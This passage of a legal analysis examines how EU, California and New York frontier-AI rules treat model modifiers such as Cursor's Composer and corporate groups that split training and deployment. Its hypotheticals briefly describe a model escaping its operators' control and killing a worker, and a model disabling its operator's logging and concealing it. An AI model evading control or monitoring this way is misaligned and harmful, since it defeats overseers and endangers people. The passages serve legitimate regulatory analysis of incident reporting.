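| **3×10^26** | 5×10^25 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| **6×10^26** | 1.9×10^26 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **6×10^26** | 2.1×10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Cursor's Composer models

Modifications above the one-third threshold already exist. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released a coding model called Composer 2. Its launch post did not mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to Dataconomy.

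Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, wrote on 20 March that only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model went into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. On those figures, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot, or about nine times the EU's one-third threshold.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company used that compute. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after testing candidate models on coding knowledge and other measures. It continued pre-training the model on a large dataset, mostly of code, then used reinforcement learning on simulated programming tasks. The report gives no figure for total compute.

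Robinson gave a rounded fraction in a social media post and did not explain what he had counted. The Commission's method could give a different share, because for a model without systemic risk it counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. Cursor might therefore leave out some of the compute its model used to attempt tasks during reinforcement learning. But Robinson's figure would have to overstate Cursor's compute ninefold for the actual amount to be as low as the threshold.

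If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it is therefore probably the model's provider there. Cursor would find it difficult to argue that a specialised coding model is not general-purpose, because the Commission treats code as a form of text, the base is a general model, and Cursor's own report describes Composer answering questions and writing plans. Cursor also could not easily pass the role to another company. Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's training platform under an authorised commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026), but Cursor chose the data and the tasks, and sells the result as its own.

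Whether Cursor also has the systemic-risk duties depends on Composer 2's total training compute, which nobody has published. If the base model, Kimi K2.5, accounted for a quarter of that compute, the total exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold when the base took more than 2.5×10^24. The report lists about 32 billion active parameters for Kimi K2.5, meaning those it uses at any one time. With that number, the Commission's formula, which is only approximate for this type of model, gives 2.5×10^24 FLOP for the base after about 13 trillion training tokens. The language models on the Commission's list, all much smaller, trained on between 3 trillion and 36 trillion tokens, so Composer 2 may well be above the threshold.

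Composer 2 is probably not a frontier model in California or New York, where the threshold is much higher. Its total training compute would exceed 10^26 FLOP only if the base model had taken more than 2.5×10^25, which by the same formula means about 130 trillion tokens. If the base had taken between 2.5×10^25 and 3.3×10^25 FLOP, Cursor's status would have depended on which of the two readings applies, because the total would exceed 10^26 but Cursor's own three-quarters would not.

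Cursor modified its next model, Composer 2.5, more heavily. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports Cursor's claim that 85% of the model's compute budget went to Cursor's additional training. If the remaining 15% went to training the base model, the compute for Cursor's additional training was 17 times the EU threshold.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that the model started from the same version of Kimi K2.5. It also says that Cursor and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute. The rules on modification will not matter for that model because it is not built on another one. If Composer 2.5 took more than 10^25 FLOP and the tenfold increase is relative to Composer 2.5, the new model would exceed the states' threshold.

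### Criticism of compute as the measure

The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. It uses compute because the measure combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in one number, which companies can estimate fairly easily. The Commission says that it will keep looking for other criteria, particularly ones that smaller companies could use, and that it may take benchmark results into account.

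Compute is a weaker proxy for the risk of a modification than for the risk of a whole model. It takes a lot of training to make a model generally more capable, but very little to make it more dangerous in one respect. Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and someone who has the weights can undo much of that training with a small fraction of 1% of the original compute. Any compute threshold low enough to cover this would also cover ordinary fine-tuning.

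The Commission can answer that the test is a significant change, including a change in systemic risk, and that the one-third threshold is only an indication. A company that stripped the safety training from a model with systemic risk might then become its provider, however little compute it used. But the FAQ weakens this answer by telling companies that they become providers "specifically when" they exceed the threshold. A modifier that relied on that sentence would think it unfair if the Commission later fined it for a smaller modification.

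The drawback of the open-ended test is its vagueness. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the guidelines leave the meaning of "significant change" to case-by-case assessment and offer little detail. A clear numerical threshold would do little for small companies if they also had to work out whether a vaguer test applied to them.

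Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with a structured check of whether the modification introduces new risks or increases existing ones. The original developer would test the base model under general conditions, and the modifier would test its own version in the setting where people will use it. If the developer keeps a copy of the base model, anyone investigating a harmful output can run the same request on both versions and see whether the modification caused it.

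This would catch the removal of safety training, which a pure compute test misses. It would also require every modifier to do some checking, including the many whose changes are harmless. Two careful companies could still reach different conclusions about the same model. Hacker and Holweg would offer small and medium-sized companies simpler ways to comply. They would also match the test to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, so that a company whose modification made it a new provider would also count as the product's manufacturer and could face claims for defects.

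A relative threshold also has a weakness for the largest models. A company that modifies a 6×10^26 FLOP base model with 1.9×10^26 FLOP has used more compute than the state laws require for a frontier model built from scratch, and it would be a frontier developer in California and New York on either reading. In the EU, its modification falls just short of one third of the base model's compute. The Commission's concern for equal treatment makes sense for small models, where a fixed threshold would penalise whoever chose the larger base, but it is less convincing when the modification alone is 19 times the threshold for systemic risk.

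## When one group company trains the model and another deploys it

In the hypothetical corporate group, the parent has $40 billion in revenue. The lab, in Texas, trains a model with 3×10^26 FLOP and gives the product company the weights on 1 February 2027. The product company fine-tunes the model with another 10^25 FLOP and starts selling the result on 1 June in San Francisco, New York and Paris. All three laws apply by then.

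The lab is a large frontier developer under both the California and New York laws. If the lab's compute counts towards the product company's total, the product company is one too, and both have the heavier duties. If only the product company's own compute counts, which is the better reading, neither law covers the company that deals with the customers, and the public depends on the lab's duties.

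### Whether a sister company is a "third party"

The lab's transparency report is due when it makes the model "available to a third party", a term that neither state law defines. If the product company is a third party, the lab deploys the model on 1 February; otherwise, the handover is internal.

The product company is a separate legal person, which makes it a third party in many legal settings. Both laws also use the word "affiliate" for related companies, so drafters who wanted to exclude sister companies from the definition of deployment could have written "a third party other than an affiliate".

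On the other hand, SB 53 also uses "third party" elsewhere, and the New York State Legislature kept the phrase in those places. A large developer's framework must describe how it uses "third parties" to assess catastrophic risk, and its transparency reports must state how far "third-party evaluators" were involved. If a sister company were a third party, a group could set up a testing subsidiary and report its work as outside evaluation. Courts normally give a phrase one meaning throughout a statute. The framework must also cover the decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and most people in a corporate group would describe a tool shared by two subsidiaries as internal.

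The passages about evaluators are the best evidence in the text, and they suggest that a third party is someone outside the corporate group. They aren't conclusive, because "third-party evaluator" is also an industry term for an independent tester, and the drafters may have used it without considering such groups.

Giving a model to a third party mainly for developing or evaluating it is not deployment. Fine-tuning is a kind of development, but this exception can't cover everyone who receives a model in order to change it, because the definition of deployment includes making a model available for "modification". The exception fits a contractor that improves a model and hands it back. The product company keeps the model and sells it, so its main purpose is commercial, unless it spent the first months only testing whether the model was good enough to sell.

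### What follows for the transparency report

If the product company is a third party, the lab must publish its report by 1 February, four months before any customer can use the model, so competitors would learn that the model exists. The lab may redact trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The lab would have to publish the same report even if the group never sold the model and only let a sister company use it for bookkeeping.

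That report would also describe the wrong version of the model, the one from before the product company's fine-tuning. It's unclear whether anyone would owe a new report for the fine-tuned version, since the product company isn't a frontier developer and the lab doesn't hand that version over to anyone.

If the product company is not a third party, the lab does not deploy the model on 1 February. The product company makes the model available to the public on 1 June, but it has no duty to report. On this reading, neither law requires anyone to publish a report on the model.

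A court could avoid that result by holding that the lab makes the model available to the customers through the product company. The definition doesn't require the developer to deliver the model directly, and we ordinarily say that a manufacturer makes its goods available to the public through shops. The lab would then owe one report by 1 June, when customers first get the model, and it would make sense for the report to describe the version they get.

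This seems the best reading, but a lab could argue that the drafters deliberately left out indirect supply, because the definition of an affiliate expressly covers control exercised "directly or indirectly" and the definition of deployment has no such words. In California, the instruction to construe SB 53 liberally weakens that argument, and in New York the regulator could reject it by issuing a rule.

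### Use inside the group

The lab's regular summaries to the two states must cover "internal use" of its model. Suppose the lab has 80 researchers and the product company has 2,000 engineers, who let the model write and run code on the group's servers from February. Most of the risky use before the launch would then happen at the product company.

If the product company counts as an outsider, its engineers' work is not internal use, and the lab can leave it out of the summaries. The state would have the February transparency report but no regular updates on what the engineers do with the model. If the product company counts as an insider, its use belongs in the summaries, which is better for the state because it learns about the riskiest use while it is happening.

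A court should reject any argument that use of the model by the product company's engineers is neither deployment nor internal use, and so falls under no reporting duty. A lab might argue that the product company is not a third party because it belongs to the group, and that the company's use is not internal because the company is not the lab. But the laws pair deployment with internal use when they describe the decisions a developer must review, which makes sense only if a model's use outside the developer is one or the other.

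Even on the wider view of internal use, the duty covers only a summary of "any assessment", so a lab that has never assessed the product company's use has nothing to send. The framework partly makes up for this, since it must describe how the lab assesses and manages the risks of internal use, and the lab must follow it. But a framework that mentions only the lab's own staff would leave out the 2,000 engineers.

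### Incidents that the product company sees first

Suppose that on 10 July the product company's support staff learn that the model, while running a customer's machinery, escaped its operators' control and caused a worker's death. This is a critical safety incident under both states' laws. The staff discuss it with the company's lawyers for three weeks and tell the lab on 31 July.

Only the lab has a duty to report, and its deadline (15 days in California, 72 hours in New York) runs from when it learns of an incident. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, but it doesn't normally attribute one subsidiary's knowledge to another.

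| | If only the lab's own knowledge counts | If the product company's knowledge counts too |
|---|---|---|
| **California deadline** | 15 August | 25 July |
| **New York deadline** | 3 August | 13 July |

In the right-hand column, both deadlines have passed before the lab hears of the death. In the left-hand column, the lab is on time in both states, although the report New York requires within three days would arrive more than three weeks after the group first knew of the death. If the product company never told the lab, the deadlines in that column would never start.

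The product company could still report the incident voluntarily. Both states must let any member of the public report a critical safety incident, but their agencies are only required to review reports from frontier developers.

Deception by a model counts as an incident only if the model deceives "the frontier developer" in order to subvert that developer's controls or monitoring. After 1 June, the model runs on the product company's servers and under its monitoring. If the model disables the product company's logging and hides the fact, it has deceived a company that is not a frontier developer. The lab could argue that it has nothing to report, even if the same behaviour on its own servers would clearly have been reportable. The definition of catastrophic risk is wider on this point, because it includes a model that evades the control of its developer "or user".

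California's new whistleblower rules also bind only frontier developers, so they do not stop the product company from punishing an engineer who reports a danger from the model. The engineer would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 leaves intact. That section protects employees who report violations of law, but the danger may not involve one.

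Groups often share safety staff. If the same team monitors the model for both companies, the lab discovers an incident when that team does. The framework also has to describe how the lab identifies critical safety incidents, which would be hard if the lab received no information from the company running its model.

### Treating the companies as one person, or one as the other's agent

In New York, the regulator could treat the lab and the product company as a group acting in concert, and therefore as one frontier developer. The customers would then be third parties, and what the support staff learned on 10 July would immediately count as the developer's knowledge.

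This can work without making the rule on affiliates' revenue redundant. If only the two subsidiaries that worked on the model form the group, the parent stays outside it, and its $40 billion in revenue still counts only because of that rule. The regulator could adopt this version by rule, though it would need to specify which company files the reports. California's law has no such wording, so the argument is much harder there.

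Agency law can apply in both states. Under the common law, one company is another's agent when both agree that it will act on the other's behalf and under its control. If the product company sells the model as the lab's agent, the sale is legally the lab's own act, and what the product company learns in doing that work generally counts as the lab's knowledge.

Agency is hard to establish between sister companies because they rarely control each other. Both take their instructions from the parent, and common ownership alone doesn't make one the agent of the other. In the invented group, the product company sells on its own account and keeps the money, while the lab has no revenue, which suggests that the product company isn't the lab's agent. A distribution agreement could change this by letting the lab set the conditions of use and suspend the model. But the group's own lawyers write that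 agreement, so agency would close the gap mostly for groups that want it closed.

If the product company ordered the training run and the lab carried it out, the product company "initiated the training". Like the bank that commissioned a model from a specialist firm, it is probably a frontier developer itself. The state could look for evidence of this in budgets and board papers. If the sales side decides what the lab trains, the group would find it difficult to present the product company as a mere customer.

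### The lab's duty to consider "use"

The definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. A regulator might rely on "use" to bring the product company's activities into the lab's risk assessments. The wording makes that argument harder, because the definition refers to the developer's use and the engineers work for the product company.

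"Development" is a stronger basis. The definition applies if the lab's development of the model will foreseeably and materially contribute to mass harm. If the lab knows that its sister will sell the model to the public, harm from those sales is a foreseeable result of building it. The lab's framework and assessments should therefore cover the sales, whatever "third party" and "internal use" mean.

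This only brings the risk into documents that the lab has to write anyway. It doesn't produce a transparency report, and the incident-reporting deadlines still depend on what the lab knows. But if the lab voluntarily commits in its framework to treat a release by any affiliate as its own deployment, and to require affiliates to report incidents to it within a day, each state can enforce those promises against the lab.

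### Splitting the training between subsidiaries

A group could also try to avoid the state laws by dividing the training between two companies. Suppose the lab pre-trains a model with 9×10^25 FLOP and the product company adds 9×10^25 of reinforcement learning. The model took 1.8×10^26 in total, but neither company exceeded the 10^26 threshold. The rule that adds up a developer's own training stages doesn't put either company over the threshold if each stage has a different developer.

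The parent is the most likely target. If its executives planned both stages, it initiated the training of a frontier model and intended to use the full 1.8×10^26 operations through its subsidiaries. The parent could reply that the subsidiaries used the compute, but a court would have good reason to reject an argument that lets a group choose its regulatory status through its corporate structure. In New York, two subsidiaries that carry out one training plan are also an obvious example of persons acting in concert.

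The same split does not avoid the EU's rules. Each subsidiary's stage alone uses nine times the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, and the second stage uses as much compute as the first, well above the one-third threshold for modifications.

### Which group company is the provider in the EU

None of the European Commission's four examples of a provider involves a corporate group, so the ordinary test applies to each company separately. The result depends heavily on the group's internal arrangements.

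If the lab trains the model on its own initiative and the product company offers it in Paris under the lab's name, the lab is the provider. If the product company commissions the lab to train the model and sells it under the product company's own name, the product company is the provider. The parent can also be the provider if it has the lab develop the model and puts it on the market through the product company under the parent's trademark.

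The phrase "its own name or trademark" is harder to apply when a product company sells under a licensed group brand, because a parent or a separate holding company often owns the trademark. The phrase probably includes a brand that a company has the right to use as its own, since it would be strange if the model had no provider, but the wording doesn't establish this.

The most awkward case arises when a lab trains a model for itself and a product company then sells it under its own name. The lab has not put its name on the model, and the product company neither developed nor ordered it. Under the Commission's supply-chain rule, the lab is the provider unless it has clearly excluded the EU market. Such an exclusion would look artificial if the parent that controls both companies had already planned a launch in Paris.

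### Whether supply inside a group counts

If the product company is in Paris and receives the weights on 1 February, the lab may have placed the model on the EU market that day. The EU AI Act's definition of making a model available has no exception for supply to a sister company.

The European Commission reads the term in line with the Blue Guide, which describes making a product available as an offer or agreement between two or more legal or natural persons to transfer ownership, possession or another right in it. A licence from the lab to the product company fits that description, because the two are separate legal persons and the description doesn't require payment. The opposing argument is that a model passed between companies in the same group has not reached a market.

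The Blue Guide also assumes that the manufacturing stage is over. That helps the lab if the product company will fine-tune the model before selling it, because the group can present the February version as unfinished. It helps much less if the product company could have sold that version without changes.

Whether a handover within the group counts as placing the model on the EU market usually affects when the duties begin more than whether they apply. When the product company's service goes on sale in Paris on 1 June, the model is on the EU market under either reading. If the February handover counted, the technical documentation, copyright policy, training summary and appointment of the lab's EU representative would have been due four months earlier. A cautious group would have these in place before the weights reach a European subsidiary.

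The date could matter more for a model that the group never sells. If a Paris subsidiary uses the lab's model to screen job applicants, the Commission would still consider the model on the market, because that use affects people's rights. If the subsidiary just uses it to summarise meetings, the lab has a provider's duties only if handing over the model counted as supplying it on the market.

If the lab is the provider, it must give its sister company the same documentation as any other company building on the model. The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as certain recruitment tools, to have a written agreement with any "third party" that supplies its AI model. As in California, it is unclear whether a sister company counts as a third party, but this wouldn't matter if the two companies signed a short agreement.

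### Fine-tuning on the provider's behalf

The European Commission treats later development "by the provider or on behalf of the provider" as part of the same model. A downstream modifier is a company that is distinct from the original provider and does not act for it. The product company is distinct from the lab, so its position depends on whether it fine-tunes the model on the lab's behalf.

In the invented group, the product company does not become a provider on either view. If it fine-tunes on the lab's behalf, there is no new model. If it fine-tunes on its own behalf, it uses 10^25 FLOP, a thirtieth of the original compute and far below the one-third threshold. The lab's duties, however, depend on which view applies. If the fine-tuning was on the lab's behalf, the lab's documentation, training summary and risk assessment must cover the changes. Otherwise, the lab can argue that these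 documents need only cover the version it handed over, and the version that Parisians use may have no complete documentation.

Whether the product company acts for the lab or for itself matters more when the modification is larger. If it had added 1.5×10^26 FLOP, half the original compute, it would still have no provider duties when acting for the lab, but acting for itself would make it the provider of a second model with systemic risk. The lab would remain the provider of the first.

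Common ownership doesn't show that one sister company acts on the other's behalf, just as it doesn't create an agency relationship in California. The Commission would probably consider who decided on the fine-tuning, who set its goals and who controls the weights. In many groups the parent made the decisions, so it fits best to treat the parent as the provider. Both subsidiaries then work on its behalf, and the group has one model and one provider. But the parent must be able to perform the provider's duties, which requires access to the lab's training records and the product company's incident reports.

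### The AI Office's supervision of the whole group

The EU still identifies the provider company by company, but since July 2026 it has looked beyond the individual company when deciding which authority supervises a product. The AI Office, part of the Commission, oversees general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems built on them. The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of systems built on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both.

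As enacted, the amendment to Article 75(1)(a) extends the AI Office's supervision to a model and a system developed "by providers forming part of the same undertaking as that provider" (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The AI Office therefore supervises the product company's chatbot even if the lab is the provider of the model inside it.

As enacted, that clause refers to the "same undertaking" and does not use the word "group". According to a Mondaq article about the negotiations, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted this wording, while the European Parliament wanted "group of undertakings". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) nevertheless describes the rule as covering the same "group of undertakings", so readers who rely on summaries may have the wrong text.

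The practical difference may be small. In EU competition law, an undertaking can contain more than one company, because the word means an economic unit, which normally includes a parent and its wholly owned subsidiaries. The lab and the product company would almost certainly belong to the same undertaking if the parent owns both outright. A joint company with two equal owners is a harder case, because it is less clear whose economic unit it belongs to.

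The European Union said in the amendment's recitals that it wanted more coherent supervision, given the reach of these systems. The AI Office's exclusive role has exceptions for systems related to certain regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for some systems of police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. The role covers companies that use a system only if they are also its provider or belong to the same undertaking as the provider. So a Paris law firm that buys the chatbot stays under the French authorities, while the parent's own French sales office comes under the AI Office.

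For the hypothetical group, the AI Office's powers solve part of the information problem that remains in California and New York. The office can order the product company to explain its system, keep documents and admit inspectors, and it can require information about the model from whichever company is the provider. Once the rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027, the product company will also have to report serious incidents to the office if they involve a high-risk system that the office supervises. The office could then learn of an incident that the lab had not heard about.

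The next table shows how the two state laws would apply to the hypothetical group if they count only a company's own compute.

| Company | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The lab** | Safety framework; summaries on internal use; incident reports within 15 days; transparency report, by 1 February if the product company is a third party, or by 1 June if sales through it count as the lab's deployment | The same, with incident reports within 72 hours, plus the disclosure statement | All provider duties for a model with systemic risk, if it trained the model on its own initiative and supplied it to the product company |
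| **The product company** | Nothing, unless it ordered the training run | Nothing, unless it ordered the training run or forms a group acting in concert with the lab | All provider duties, if it commissioned the model and sells it under its own name; otherwise only the duties for its AI system |
| **The parent** | Nothing as a developer, unless it ordered the training run | The same | All provider duties, if it had the model developed and puts it on the market under its own trademark |

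## Parent companies: ownership disclosure, fines and liability

In the hypothetical group, a parent that neither ordered the training nor sells the model under its own trademark normally has no duties of its own under these laws. But New York requires the lab to disclose its owners, and the parent's turnover may determine how large a fine the EU can impose on the lab.

### New York's disclosure statement

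Only large frontier developers have to file the statement, so the lab files it. It must give its own name, every other name it does business under, its main address and the address of each New York office. These items cover only the lab, so if the parent has its headquarters in Manhattan and the lab works entirely from Texas, the statement will list no New York office.

The lab must also name three contacts to receive inquiries from the regulator and other government bodies. The contacts don't have to be the lab's own employees, so all three could probably come from the parent's legal department.

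Under the New York State Legislature's text of the RAISE Act, if the developer or its "ultimate parent" is privately held, the disclosure statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer, or did so in the preceding five years. If the ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50% or more. The act doesn't define beneficial ownership, which usually means real power over shares, regardless of whose name is on the register.

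A lab with a listed parent seems to meet both conditions, because the lab is privately held and its ultimate parent is public. Suppose a listed company owns 60% of a lab, a foreign state's investment fund owns 30% and the staff own 10% through a trust. The statement names all three owners under the 5% rule but only the listed company under the 50% rule, so under the 50% rule the regulator doesn't learn about the fund.

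The 50% rule probably applies to privately held subsidiaries of listed companies. Most subsidiaries of listed companies are privately held, so a special rule for public parents would have almost no effect if the 5% rule covered these subsidiaries too. The passage is poorly drafted, though. It refers to "such owner" without having mentioned an owner, which suggests the drafters adapted it from another law.

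An independent private lab has to disclose more, because its list of owners includes investors with too little control to count as affiliates. A company that held 30% of the shares without controlling the lab would be listed, even though that company's revenue doesn't count in the size test. If OpenAI is privately held when it files and Microsoft still owns at least 5%, OpenAI should name Microsoft in its statement.

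The act doesn't require the statement to include a chart of the corporate group or the group's revenue, so the statement alone won't show whether a lab applied the revenue test correctly. The regulator could ask for both, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office".

A developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if a frontier model changes owner or the reported information changes materially. This includes transfers within a corporate group, such as moving ownership of the model to a holding company. A new investor with 6% of a private lab would probably be a material change. The act doesn't specify how many days a developer has to refile, but a developer without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, so a cautious company would file on the day of the deal.

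The public may be able to see some of this information. The regulator must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. This exclusion suggests that the list can include more than company names, so the regulator could probably publish the owners too. The act exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests, but not disclosure statements. A journalist could therefore request one of those statements, subject to the state's general exceptions, such as those for trade secrets.

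### The regulator's costs and the daily penalty

Under the act, large frontier developers pay for the regulator's work in "pro rata shares". The act does not specify what the shares are proportional to, which makes a big difference for a lab with no revenue. Suppose the work costs $10 million a year and only two developers have registered: the lab in the invented group and an independent lab with $30 billion in revenue.

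| Basis for the shares | Lab in the $40 billion group | Independent lab |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal shares** | $5 million | $5 million |
| **Developer's own revenue** | Nothing | $10 million |
| **Revenue including affiliates** | $5.7 million | $4.3 million |

Counting affiliates would match the test used to classify the lab as a large developer. The regulator can settle whether they count by issuing a rule.

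A company that doesn't file its disclosure statement, or doesn't correct false information in it, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. It also has to pay its share of the costs. A year's delay would cost $365,000. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* counts a missing disclosure statement among the violations that carry the act's main penalties, so the state's attorney general could seek more than that.

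The daily penalty could in theory reach the parent too, because it covers "any person" that operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure. The act doesn't define "large frontier model". If the term means a frontier model whose developer is large, a parent whose New York staff run the lab's model is operating one. Once the lab has filed, a current disclosure exists and the parent should not face the penalty. If the lab hasn't filed, the parent would have the same defence as a buyer of the weights.

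### How large the fines are and who can receive them

The California Legislature limited SB 53's civil penalties to "a large frontier developer", and New York's main penalties have the same limit. In both states they apply when such a developer:

- fails to publish or submit a required document;
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- fails to report an incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

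California's fines depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state's June 2025 bill had set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster.

If the invented lab skipped all four of its quarterly summaries on internal use in one year, and each omission counted as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $4 million in California and $10 million in New York. The June 2025 amounts would have made the New York maximum $100 million. Even $10 million is only 0.025% of the parent's annual revenue, so the penalties alone are unlikely to influence a group of that size.

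A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks both laws without facing these penalties, but each state could use older laws against it. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices, so the attorney general can sue over violations of other statutes and seek an injunction and up to $2,500 per violation. New York's attorney general can ask a court to stop repeated illegal acts in business. The states could argue that both AI laws preserve remedies under existing law. That seems stronger than a small lab's possible argument that the legislatures deliberately spared it from penalties, but no court has decided the question.

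The RAISE Act expressly rules out private lawsuits, so customers and victims cannot sue a developer in New York simply for violating it. SB 53 has no such provision, but it lets only the attorney general seek the civil penalty and lets employees sue over retaliation. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) interprets this as allowing no private suits for other violations.

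The EU has no exemption for small companies. A provider with €2 million in turnover faces the same €15 million maximum fine as one with €400 million.

### Whose turnover an EU fine is based on

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, which reproduces the EU AI Act as of 27 July 2026, the Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke its duties, withheld or falsified information, ignored a measure the Commission requested, or refused access to a model for evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's "annual total worldwide turnover" in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is higher.

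Three percent of turnover exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million. If the invented lab is the provider, the maximum fine is €15 million if only its own turnover counts and about $1.2 billion if the whole group's turnover counts.

Read literally, "their" refers to the providers, so the lab's own turnover would count. In the Act's article on fines for AI systems, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, the percentage instead applies "if the offender is an undertaking". In competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit that can include several companies. Under the Court of Justice's 2009 Akzo Nobel judgment, courts presume that a parent has decisive influence over a subsidiary it wholly owns.

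The Court of Justice applied this idea outside competition law in February 2025. Danish prosecutors had charged the furniture retailer ILVA with keeping former customers' data in breach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They wanted a fine that reflected the turnover of ILVA's whole group, but the trial court based the fine on ILVA's turnover alone. The Court of Justice ruled that "undertaking" in the GDPR has its competition-law meaning, so the maximum fine is based on the group's turnover.

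Slaughter and May's *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups* explains that the Court's adviser, the advocate general, would have used group turnover only where the parent had some involvement in the infringement. The Court did not require such involvement, but it held that the actual fine must be proportionate, so the maximum is only a starting point.

It is uncertain how far the ILVA ruling helps the Commission with AI models. Pingen (2025), in *ECJ*, suggests that it could set a precedent for the AI Act and other digital laws with similar sanctions. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* describes the fines for model providers as a percentage of group turnover. But in ILVA the Court interpreted the word "undertaking", which Article 101 of the AI Act does not contain. The Court also relied on a GDPR recital that links the word to competition law, as Noerr's *ECJ decides on upper limit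 for fines for data protection violations* explains.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, doesn't settle the question. It governs how the European Commission evaluates models and conducts cases that may end in a fine, but it refers throughout to the "provider" and doesn't define turnover. The undertakings it mentions are outside lawyers, experts and their other clients.

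The strongest argument for counting the group is that Article 101 requires fines to be dissuasive. A maximum of €15 million would hardly deter a $40 billion group, and any group could limit its fine to that amount by making a company without revenue the provider. However, the EU's lawmakers used "undertaking" elsewhere in the Act, and when they amended it in July 2026, they added the word to the rules on supervision but did not change Article 101. Courts are also reluctant to increase a penalty beyond what the law's wording allows.

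The AI Act's text favours basing fines on the provider's own turnover. The Commission will probably use the group's turnover the first time the difference is large, and the provider would then have a serious case before the Court of Justice. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also bases fines on the provider's turnover, so a ruling under that law would be the closest guide.

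If the group's turnover counts in the EU, it may not cover the same companies as the states' revenue test. California and New York count the full revenue of every affiliate, even one that runs supermarkets. Under EU competition case law, a conglomerate can contain several economic units with different activities, so a parent could argue that its supermarkets and its lab are separate undertakings. That argument would be weak if the parent closely directs both.

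If a group buys a lab that has already broken the rules, it is unclear whose turnover sets the maximum fine. The Commission can fine a provider up to five years after an infringement, or longer if its own investigation interrupts that period. Suppose a lab with $50 million in turnover breaks the rules in 2027, the $40 billion group buys it in 2028, and the Commission fines it in 2030. Using the group's turnover would multiply the maximum for something the lab did before the purchase. In a 2014 competition case about zip fasteners, the Court of Justice held that the cap for a subsidiary's conduct before its acquisition depends on the subsidiary's own turnover. The lab could ask for the same treatment.

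### When a parent is liable for its subsidiary

Even if the parent's turnover raises the maximum fine, the fine is still imposed on the lab. Noerr stresses this point about the ILVA ruling, and Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines only on providers. EU competition law lets the Commission fine the parent directly, through the concept of an undertaking. To do the same under the AI Act, the Commission would have to persuade the Court that a "provider" can also be an economic unit, which fits badly with a definition based on which company developed the model and put its name on it.

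A lab with no revenue could not pay a $1.2 billion fine without its parent's money. The parent would usually have a commercial reason to pay, because the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. Under the July rules, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can block a model as an urgent interim measure before it formally opens a case. The group would then lose its European sales whichever subsidiary was the provider.

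Neither state law makes a parent liable for a penalty on its lab. American law generally treats a parent as separate from its subsidiary, even if the parent owns the shares, elects the directors and approves the budget. A court can still hold the parent responsible for its own conduct without disregarding that separation. For example, an injured person could sue the parent for negligence if its executives overruled the lab and ordered it to release a model they knew to be dangerous.

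It is harder to hold a parent liable by piercing the corporate veil, which means disregarding the legal separation between parent and subsidiary. California courts do this only if the companies' ownership and interests are so unified that they have no real separate existence, and if holding only the subsidiary liable would be unjust. Mixed bank accounts, ignored corporate formalities and too little capital all count as evidence. New York courts ask whether the parent completely dominated the subsidiary in the transaction at issue and used that domination to commit a fraud or wrong. A court may instead apply the law of the state where the subsidiary is incorporated, often Delaware, whose courts rarely pierce the veil.

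The lab's funding would be the weak point in the hypothetical group. A lab without revenue depends on its parent, which is normal for a research subsidiary. It would look worse if the parent took the model's profits and left the lab too little money to meet foreseeable claims. Underfunding the lab is unlikely to matter for a state penalty of a few million dollars, which the parent would pay, but it could determine whether victims receive any compensation after a disaster that causes more than $1 billion in damage.

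The RAISE Act also allows a large frontier developer to argue that another person is responsible for a harm. The developer could therefore blame its parent or sister company in a damages case, although companies under the same owner rarely blame each other unless one is insolvent.

### Whistleblowers employed elsewhere in the group

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", defined as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of ...". The definition does not specify which company must employ that person, so its wording covers both an engineer at the product company who monitors the lab's model for dangerous behaviour and a risk officer at the parent.

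On that reading, the lab may not retaliate against the engineer or make her sign a contract that stops her from reporting a danger to the attorney general. It also may not do so indirectly, for example by asking the product company to dismiss her. But the new rules don't stop the product company from dismissing her on its own initiative, since it isn't a frontier developer.

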